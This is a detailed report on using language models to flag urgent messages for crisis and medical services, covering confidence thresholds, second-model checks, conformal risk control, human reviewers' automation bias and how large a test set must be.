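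The study also tried a faster method, in which the model received a list of 25, 50 or 100 labelled tweets and picked those most likely to be mislabelled. For 100 tweets, this took Llama about 3 seconds instead of 18. But the models often returned too many or too few tweets, repeated some, or altered their identification codes. When asked to quote the tweets in full, they sometimes corrected the grammar, so the quotes no longer matched. Shuffling the list often changed which tweets a model picked. GPT-4o's picks still beat random choice on every disaster, and on the humanitarian aid task they were slightly better on average than picks based on its probabilities for individual tweets. However, those picks combined answers to ten shuffled versions of each list, which cancels some of the time saved.

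Effective accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it can't show whether the checks would find missed requests for help. None of the five categories in the study's other task was for urgent needs.

### Emergencies that the model confidently misses

A person who checks only low-confidence labels will not see an emergency that the model confidently labels "not urgent". In the psychiatric test described earlier, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of their misses, so this kind of check might have found none of them. The rule that sorts messages into clear, alert or review has the same weakness, because it clears any emergency that the model rates below the lower limit.

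Newer models may be less confident when they make severe errors. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built triage conversations from real emergency department records and asked 11 models to assign one of five urgency levels. They counted an error as severe if a model gave one of the two lowest levels to a patient recorded at one of the two highest. Most of the models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors, so having a person check low-confidence answers would probably work better with these two models.

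### Asking a second model

A second model might choose a different label when the first is confidently wrong. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this idea on 300 questions that patients had posted on a health website. "Few-shot" means that the prompt included a few labelled examples. Two models each chose one of four labels for every message. If they agreed, the system accepted the label, and otherwise a person decided. Across five pairs of models, 32% to 43% of the messages went to a person.

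The reliability of agreement depended heavily on the label:

| Label that both models chose | Share correct, range over five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 54–63% |
| Clinician review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency | 45–56% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on the wrong label for 75 messages, and the published rates imply that at least 59 of those labels were too urgent. Overstating the urgency would waste clinicians' time but would not leave an emergency waiting.

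Zhou and Li suggest that a future system might accept agreement on self-care, with audits, while people review everything urgent. That would be much safer than accepting every agreement but would save less work. The pairs agreed on self-care for only 47 to 75 of the 300 messages, so people would still have to read at least 225.

The safety evidence is also limited. The four best model configurations rated none of the 26 emergencies as self-care or routine, but with so few cases the true rate of such errors could be as high as 13%. Two researchers set the final labels by reviewing labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they changed 38% of them. They had no clinician to settle disputes.

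Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so a second model's opinion may become less useful as models improve. Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors that GPT and Claude models shared, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

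For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote discards a correct answer if only one model gives it. A triage service could instead send a message to a person whenever any model calls it an emergency. This would catch more of the emergencies that a majority vote misses, but it would also give reviewers more false alarms.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a weaker check. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models answer each medical exam question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

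### Danger words and random checks

A fixed rule can send every message containing certain words to a person, whatever probability the model gives. It can catch emergencies that the model confidently misses because it doesn't depend on the model. It suits emergencies that people describe in predictable ways, such as the English cardiac arrest calls in which callers mentioned unconsciousness and abnormal breathing.

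But danger words also appear in many harmless messages. To find enough emergencies for their test, Zhou and Li sorted messages into four groups using keywords and clues from the doctors' replies. They aimed for a balanced mix of the groups, but only 8.7% of the final test messages were emergencies. If the emergency group supplied a quarter of the messages, at most about a third of that group were real emergencies. A word list would also miss the crisis line message about giving the dog to a neighbour, which contains no danger words.

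Random checks can find mistakes that no rule or second model would flag. In the earlier example, 8,830 messages a day set off no alarm, and 10 of them were emergencies. A person who read 200 of these at random each day would find one missed emergency about every four or five days. Random checks therefore help very few of the people whose messages the system missed. They are mainly useful because the service can learn from them what kinds of emergency it is missing.

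They are especially important if the system learns from its reviewers. Saketos and colleagues point out that such a system learns the correct answer only for the cases it passes to an expert. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviews of one kind of case, the system may start relying on it for all similar cases and never get the evidence that would correct this. In their simulations, a method that used simple averages of past reviews had this problem. Their own method uses a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy, so cases keep going to experts until there is enough evidence to rely on the model.

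### A statistical limit on missed emergencies

A service that has capped its miss rate at 5% needs a threshold that will also work on messages it hasn't received yet. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing one, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The service collects $n$ emergencies that people have labelled and has the model score each of them. It then picks the highest threshold at which the number missed, $m$, satisfies:

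$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit on the miss rate. With 199 labelled emergencies and a limit of 5%, $(m+1)/200$ can be at most 0.05, so the threshold can miss no more than 9 of them. The service therefore sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.

If a new emergency resembles the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when they are all ranked by score. The system misses it only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of happening. The model's probabilities do not need to be calibrated, because only the ranking matters.

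The 5% limit applies to the average miss rate over many possible samples of 199 emergencies. A single service has only one sample, and its true miss rate would usually be between about 2% and 8%. Nearly half of the services using this method would miss more than 5% of emergencies. The limit also covers all emergencies together, so a service could meet it while missing every case of a rare condition.

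If 2% of messages are emergencies, finding 199 emergencies means labelling about 10,000 messages. Using only emergencies that had set off an alarm would leave out the ones the model scores lowest and make the threshold too high. With fewer than 19 labelled emergencies, no threshold can satisfy a 5% limit, and the system has to flag everything. A 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled emergencies.

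The limit should also apply to emergencies alone. A related method, conformal prediction, is often set up so that the system is right in 90% of all cases. When emergencies are rare, a system can meet that target while missing most of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using records of 123 lung cancer patients, where the event to predict was death within two years. After they corrected one model for a change in the base rate, the share of patients needing human review fell from 100% to 42.5%, but the system also cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The overall measure only fell from 91.7% to 91.0%, so it did not reveal these errors.

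Setting a separate threshold for the patients who died reduced that 39% to 1.7%, but then 95.6% of all patients needed review. The sample used to set the threshold contained about seven deaths on average, and a 10% limit needs at least nine. With larger samples, about 85% of patients still needed review.

Tests of these methods on emergency messages are hard to find, and results from other fields suggest that reviewers could have many messages to check. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) predicted early births from electrical recordings of the womb. It came close to its 90% target but left 72.7% of cases undecided. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the approach to text classifiers such as phishing filters, but it limits false alarms, which would save reviewers' time without limiting missed emergencies.

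Conformal risk control assumes that new emergencies resemble the labelled ones. A new disaster breaks this assumption, but a rise in the number of similar emergencies does not, because the threshold depends only on emergencies. For example, if half of the emergencies during a flood come from people trapped on roofs, and the threshold misses 30% of those and 5% of the rest, it misses 17.5% overall. The calculation does not show this because the 199 labelled emergencies included no floods. Until the service has labelled enough of the new messages, the safest response is to send more of them to people, although those people will already be very busy.

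### When reviewers are few

If a service receives 10,000 messages a day and has people check 20% of them, its staff must read 2,000 a day. If a storm raises the total to 30,000, the same staff can read less than 7%. The clear, alert or review rule can account for this by raising the cost of a review as the queue grows, because each extra message delays those behind it.

With the imperfect reviewer described above and a review cost of 0.2, review is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is between 1.4% and 25%. If the cost rises to 0.6, the range shrinks to between 3.6% and 12%. The system then handles the messages outside this range without review, raising alerts for those between 12% and 25% and clearing those between 1.4% and 3.6%. Above a cost of about 0.81, review is never worthwhile, and the system returns to the single alarm threshold of 4.8%. These figures keep the cost of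 a false alarm at 1, but that cost would also rise if ambulance crews were busy.

Researchers call the general problem "learning to defer", which means learning from past cases when a person should decide instead of the model. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this work involves one model and one person, and learns the rule from data collected beforehand. Saketos and colleagues add a queue. Their rule passes a case to an expert when:

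$$c_e\,(1-h) > M(b)$$

Here $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $h$ is the model's accuracy at the confidence level it reports. $M(b)$ is the cost of adding a case to a queue of $b$, including the delay to later cases. As the queue grows, $M(b)$ rises, so the system sends a person only the cases where the model is least accurate.

In simulations using mathematics and medical questions, this method generally did much better than methods that ignored the queue, except when experts could answer every case immediately. Learning the model's actual accuracy was also important. On the medical questions, a rule that assumed the model's confidence was accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

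An emergency service could use the principle but not the exact rule, because the rule treats waiting as equally harmful in every case, and a delay matters far more for a cardiac arrest than for a sore throat. The simulations also assume that experts never err. They keep the mix of cases the same, so they do not test a sudden disaster. When the queue is full, the system accepts the model's answer. An emergency service would do better to raise an alert for the riskier messages it has no time to review.

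### Asking the sender

A follow-up question can sometimes settle a case without a reviewer. For the patient with the swollen calf, "Are you short of breath?" may be enough. Relying on the answer can lead to misses and false alarms, as relying on a reviewer can, and the main drawback is the delay. The question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change what the service does.

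Questions helped a simple program judge urgency in the conversations that Zhu and colleagues built. The program estimated each patient's urgency level after every answer. Its uncertainty fell from 1.61, which means that all five levels seem equally likely, to about 1.04 after ten questions. By then it chose the recorded level 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

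In a separate test, 11 models asked the questions themselves. They had obtained about 19% of the facts the patient could provide after two questions, and about 53% after six. Four more questions added only 5 to 14 percentage points, so long interviews may not be worth the delay. But another model simulated the patients, and real people may misunderstand a question or stop replying.

The system also has to detect that a fact is missing, which the models tested on CARE-Bench often failed to do. After it sends a follow-up question, it can keep the message in the review queue so that waiting for an answer doesn't delay a human check. If no answer comes within a few minutes, the message should move up the queue, because the sender may have become too ill to type.

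## How well human reviewers catch the model's errors

The number of model errors that human reviewers find depends on which messages reach them and whether they see the model's label before making up their own minds. Real reviewers are less consistent than the one in the earlier cost calculations, who caught 90% of emergencies whatever label the model had given them.

### Three ways to arrange a review

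In the example of 10,000 messages, the model flags 190 of the 200 emergencies and misses 10. Suppose that a reviewer working alone would find 180 of the 200, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

A reviewer who sees only the alarms cannot catch the 10 emergencies the model missed. The reviewer will also cancel about 19 of the 190 real alarms by mistake, so the service finds 171 emergencies instead of the 190 it would find with no reviewer. Review may still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who correctly clears 95% of harmless messages cuts the false alarms from 980 to about 49.

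A service can instead have a person approve or change the model's label on every message. The person can then catch the 10 misses but has to read all 10,000 messages. Real alarms outnumber misses 19 to 1, so a reviewer who found every miss but wrongly cancelled just over 5% of the real alarms would leave as many emergencies missed as before.

The person can also decide first and then see the model's label as a second opinion. The model will flag 19 of the 20 emergencies that the person missed, but it will miss 9 of the 180 that the person caught. If the person switches to the model's label in two-thirds of the disagreements where the model is right and one-third of those where it is wrong, the number of emergencies caught rises from 180 to about 190.

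| Arrangement | Messages the person reads | Emergencies found, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 190 |
| Person alone | 10,000 | 180 |
| Person checks only the alarms | 1,170 | 171 |
| Person approves every label without question | 10,000 | 190 |
| Person decides first, then may revise | 10,000 | 190 |
| An alarm from either one counts | 10,000 | 199 |

In the last row, neither the reviewer nor the model can cancel the other's alarm, so the service misses an emergency only when both miss it, but false alarms rise to about 1,420. The figure of 199 is also optimistic, because people and models often find the same messages hard.

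### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a Copenhagen trial that tested alerts on live emergency calls before large language models were in common use. Software transcribed each call and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

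The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model detected between September 2018 and December 2019. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds earlier.

Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model had a sensitivity of 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Its sensitivity on recorded calls from 2014 had been 84.1%, according to *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024) from ILCOR, an international committee on resuscitation. The model was therefore about as sensitive in live use as on recordings, but dispatchers gained little from it.

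One reason is that the model mostly detected cardiac arrests that dispatchers also recognised. Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The trial's sample size was based on a difference of 10 points. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in recognition to a 7-point rise.

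The other reason is that dispatchers still missed 22 arrests after seeing a correct alert. More than four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers had some reason to doubt the next one. The tool also gave no explanation for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and improved on calls without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

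If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Obeying every alert would therefore have been better if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance.

An assistant can improve a decision only when it disagrees with the person. Let $d_1$ be the share of cases in which the person would be wrong and the model is right, and $a$ the share of those in which the person accepts the model's answer. Let $d_2$ be the share in which the person would be right and the model is wrong, and $g$ the share of those in which the person gives in. Then:

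$$\text{change in accuracy} = a\,d_1 - g\,d_2$$

For the 654 arrests in Copenhagen, $d_2$ is zero because every alert was correct, and $d_1$ is about 9.5%. The observed gain of 2.6 points implies that alerts corrected only about 27% of the dispatchers' misses. The formula does not include the model's overall accuracy. Even a very accurate model adds little if it is right about the same cases as the person, or if the person ignores it when they disagree.

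### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models write fluently, so their wrong answers can sound convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on using such models and evaluating their output. Half received the advice unchanged, and the other half received advice into which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the unchanged advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

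If the doctors lost nothing on the three cases with sound advice, they lost about 28 points on each of the cases with flawed advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

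In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could then revise their own. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%).

Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the model's cited sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. These samples are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder.

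Average accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and doctors accepted the model's correction in 110 of them. In terms of the formula, doctors gained 14.9 percentage points from the model's corrections and lost 2.3 to its mistakes. They lost about another 0.8 points by changing right answers in other cases.

A doctor can also agree with a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. The model generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the model's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time with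 suggestions shown and 38.8% of the time with them hidden. Most of these matching errors would therefore have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and the team included the tool's maker, Medsys AI.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions, at least when they read images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

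### Evidence that assistance helps

Some of the strongest evidence for assistance comes from the same studies. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work with no AI advice or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points. The table compares this result with those of the two other studies that measured accuracy with and without advice.

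| Study | Participants | Change in average accuracy | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology doctors | +11.8 points | Doctors gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 decisions |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 101 radiologists in four groups | +12.2 points | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | +12.3 points | Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% when the advice was hidden |

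In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through difficult cases. They scored 75% with ordinary reference tools and 82% or 85% with a version of GPT-4, depending on whether the doctor's or the model's assessment came first. The model alone scored about as well as the assisted doctors.

People also ignore good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but doctors left out many of its appropriate recommendations. Plans that included them all would have outscored both the doctors' actual plans and the model. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who gained nothing on average from a model that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little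 weight.

These results are compatible with the losses in Pakistan because the trials measured different things. A trial with errors in half its cases shows well how bad advice affects decisions, but not how often bad advice would occur at work. A trial that uses the model's natural errors gives a better estimate of the average effect, but usually includes too few errors to measure the harm precisely. If, for example, correct advice adds 15 percentage points to accuracy and wrong advice takes away 30, assistance helps on average as long as the model is wrong in fewer than a third of cases.

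An emergency service has to do that calculation separately for emergencies, because a model can be accurate overall and still miss many of them. Reviewers who followed such a model's labels could become more accurate overall while missing more people in danger.

The rate of harm across all cases can be low simply because the model is rarely wrong. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), doctors adopted a wrong prediction with harmful effect in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so doctors adopted its prediction with harmful effect in 10% of the cases where it was wrong.

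Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but comparing overall patterns could easily miss a few harmful cases.

### Why rare errors are hard to spot

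In the example, 10 of the 8,830 messages that set off no alarm are emergencies, so a person checking them would see one emergency in every 883 messages. Research on visual search suggests that rarity itself makes people miss things. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures miss far more targets when targets seldom appear, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of pictures or fewer.

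Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test cases into the normal workload of a breast screening practice, where cancer was rare, and also gave radiologists a set in which it was common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the other set.

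People may miss rare targets because, after finding nothing for hours, they stop looking sooner or want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The model's missed emergencies make up 0.11% of the messages without an alarm. A reviewer who found 27% of them would catch about 3 of the 10, compared with 9 at the 90% rate assumed earlier. Improving the model would make its misses rarer, and perhaps harder for a reviewer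 to find.

These experiments used pictures, so their figures should not be applied directly to text. A person scanning an X-ray may never look at the right spot, whereas a reviewer can read all of a short message. But a reader's attention can also wander, and someone who expects a routine request may read an ambiguous sentence as one. Reviewers probably miss less in text than in pictures, but only a test with messages could show how much less.

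Reviewers can also overlook a missed emergency because the model's output may contain no visible error. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on medical consultations, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor may find it harder to notice that a treatment plan lacks an urgent test than that it includes a dangerous drug, because the plan can look complete without the test.

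### Testing the remedies

Reviewers can be asked to judge before they see the model's label, to protect against automation bias. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this order did not improve the overall result. Doctors who wrote their own answers first scored 3 points lower than those who saw the model's analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points lower. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, also found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from one to the other.

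However, the model in Everett's trial was usually right, so the result mainly shows that good advice is useful early. Having people judge before they see the model's label might still help them resist bad advice. It also records their own answer, so a service can count how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the label. The model should not see the person's answer beforehand, because Everett and colleagues saw signs that their model's answers were biased towards the doctors', despite an instruction to analyse the case independently.

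The evidence for planting test cases is stronger. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattering known targets through the task and telling people afterwards whether they were right also reduced misses, but mostly for the kinds of target the researchers had planted. A service that planted only test messages about heart attacks might therefore do little to help its reviewers recognise strokes.

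Adding 100 invented emergencies to the 8,830 messages without an alarm would raise the share of emergencies from 0.11% to about 1.2%. The service would also learn what share of the invented emergencies its reviewers find. The software would have to intercept each invented emergency after the reviewer's decision, before anyone sent an ambulance.

Showing evidence can help or mislead reviewers, depending on its form. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when the model's top choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed it 63–80% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's diagnoses were also right more often in that format. On cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant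 benefit. For emergency messages, quoting the sender's own words may be safer than citing outside sources, since the reviewer can check the quote immediately. The reviewer should still read the rest of the message, because the model may not have quoted the sentence that reveals the danger.

A warning about the particular answer seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two warnings together, so it can't show which one worked.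 Other models may detect deliberate errors more easily than natural errors that they would also make, so those could get a green light.

The case for time limits and workload caps is weaker. Forcing people to slow down did not help in the visual search experiments, although rushing reviewers could still do harm. At 15 seconds a message, reading the 8,830 messages without an alarm would take almost 37 hours a day, which is full-shift work for about five people. A cap protects reviewers' attention only if the service can send the excess messages elsewhere. Shorter sessions are a sensible precaution against lapses in attention, and a service could test them by comparing how many planted emergencies reviewers find early and late in a shift.

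Dispatchers in Copenhagen doubted the software's alerts, which were mostly false. Blomberg and colleagues recommended both reducing false alarms and improving how dispatchers and the software work together. Without fewer false alarms, alarm fatigue would undermine any training that encourages staff to trust the alerts.

### When a flag does not lead to a warning

A service can also fail after it has detected a danger. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in a mass shooting that included an attack on the town's secondary school (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The province has since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the shooting but failed to warn the police, and never delivered promised safety reforms (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew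 of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

Those are the province's allegations, and they do not establish who at OpenAI, if anyone, read the flagged conversations. Documents might show who did, but OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce them, as The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

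If a person did review the flag, the decision not to call the police could have come from their own judgement or from a company rule about when to call. Training might correct poor judgement, but it would not fix a bad rule. Calling the police about every flag would also cause harm, as the school alerts in Tennessee showed.

Any service that handles threats or suicidal messages can separately measure how often staff escalate the emergencies that reviewers recognise. Suppose the model flags 95% of emergencies, reviewers recognise 90% of those, and staff escalate 80% of the ones that reviewers recognise. Help then starts for only 68% of emergencies, even though each figure looks fairly good alone. Planted cases should therefore test the decision about whom to call as well as the reviewer's label, and the service should record the reason whenever someone decides not to call.

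## What testing should show before a tool is used

A service can find many of a tool's errors before anyone depends on it. Testing has four stages: a test on past messages, stress tests, a silent trial on live messages, and a controlled trial in which some staff have the tool and others don't. Later stages usually cost more, so a tool that fails an early stage should not move on to the next.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
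|---|---|---|
| Past messages | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate on known cases | Whether live messages are similar |
| Stress tests | Which changes in wording, language or detail alter the label | How often those changes occur in real messages |
| Silent trial | Error rates, calibration and alarm numbers on local live messages | What staff do when they see the output |
| Controlled trial | Whether staff do better with the tool than without it | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

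### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a classifier misses a share $m$ of emergencies. If a test contains $n$ unrelated emergencies, the chance that the classifier catches all of them is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tool misses none of 300 emergencies in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than about 1%. If 2% of messages are emergencies, finding 300 of them requires labelling about 15,000 random messages, and if 0.2% are, it requires about 150,000. The usual two-sided 95% interval is slightly stricter. With no misses among $n$ emergencies, its upper limit is about $3.7/n$, compared with $3/n$ for the one-sided limit used here.

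A tool that misses a few emergencies can still meet the 1% limit, but the test has to be larger:

| Emergencies missed | Emergencies needed | Random messages at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 23,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 52,500 |

The service has to fix the size of the test in advance and count every attempt. A tool with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of missing none of 300 emergencies. If a vendor tested ten such tools, each on a separate set of 300 emergencies, and published only the best result, the chance that this result showed no misses would be about 40%.

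*Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports one of the stronger results. The American hospital group Mass General Brigham tested six models on 1,303 messages that patients had sent through its online portal, and GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. By the $3/n$ rule, its true miss rate could still be about 2.2%, which would mean four missed emergencies a day in the example with 200.

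Many tests are far smaller. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models correctly classified all 12 of the most urgent cases, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. The study advises caution because the cases were invented and fairly clear-cut. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a model identified 12 of 13 critical patients, giving a 95% interval of 0.2% to 36% for its miss rate. The patient it missed had white discharge with itching and burning, which usually suggests a minor infection, so the reference label may have been wrong. With only 13 critical patients, correcting that one label would lower the measured miss rate from 8% to zero.

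### Why variants of one case add little

The $3/n$ rule assumes that each emergency gives the tool a separate chance to fail. Changing a patient's name or age rarely does that, because a model that misunderstands the illness will probably misunderstand it in every variant. If a test has $n$ answers, with $k$ variants of each case, and $r$ is the correlation between answers to the same case, the number of independent emergencies it is worth is roughly:

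$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

A test with 10 emergencies in 30 variants each has 300 answers. If $r$, the correlation between answers to variants of the same emergency, is 0.8, those answers carry about as much information as 12 independent emergencies, and zero misses would show only that the miss rate is below about 22%. A perfect score gives no information about $r$, since there are no misses to compare, so it is safer to treat the test as having 10 cases, not 300. The 52% miss rate reported for ChatGPT Health was so uncertain for the same reason, as it came from only four emergency vignettes.

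Real messages can be related too. A hundred posts may describe the same flooded street, and a patient may write three times in one night about the same illness.

### Building the test set

A good test set has two parts. The first is a random sample of real messages at the true base rate, used to measure false alarms and calibration. With 2,000 messages, a service could measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 1.3 percentage points, but the sample would include only about 40 emergencies. The second part therefore adds enough known emergencies to measure sensitivity. The service should still calculate precision at the true base rate.

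The emergencies added to the test set should come from ambulance, hospital or death records where possible. If the service collects only those that staff recognised at the time, the test will leave out the confusing ones.

Tests on past records often include few or none of the most urgent cases. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026) covered seven months at a hospital in Lille, France, but included only 657 of 73,236 visits, few of them highly urgent. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used real Korean triage conversations but left out the most urgent patients. Such studies may show how well a model sorts ordinary visits, but they provide little evidence about missed emergencies.

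Synthetic cases are a poor replacement for real ones. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each urgency level. The best models triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly but agreed with an existing triage algorithm on only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. The algorithm also makes mistakes, so the second figure doesn't measure accuracy. But a service that had tested the models only on synthetic cases would have had little warning of how often they would disagree with its current system.

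For disaster messages, the service should test the tool on whole events that were not used in training or prompt design. Messages from one patient should likewise not be divided between development and testing. Spelling mistakes, half-finished sentences and mixed languages should stay in the text, because live messages will contain them.

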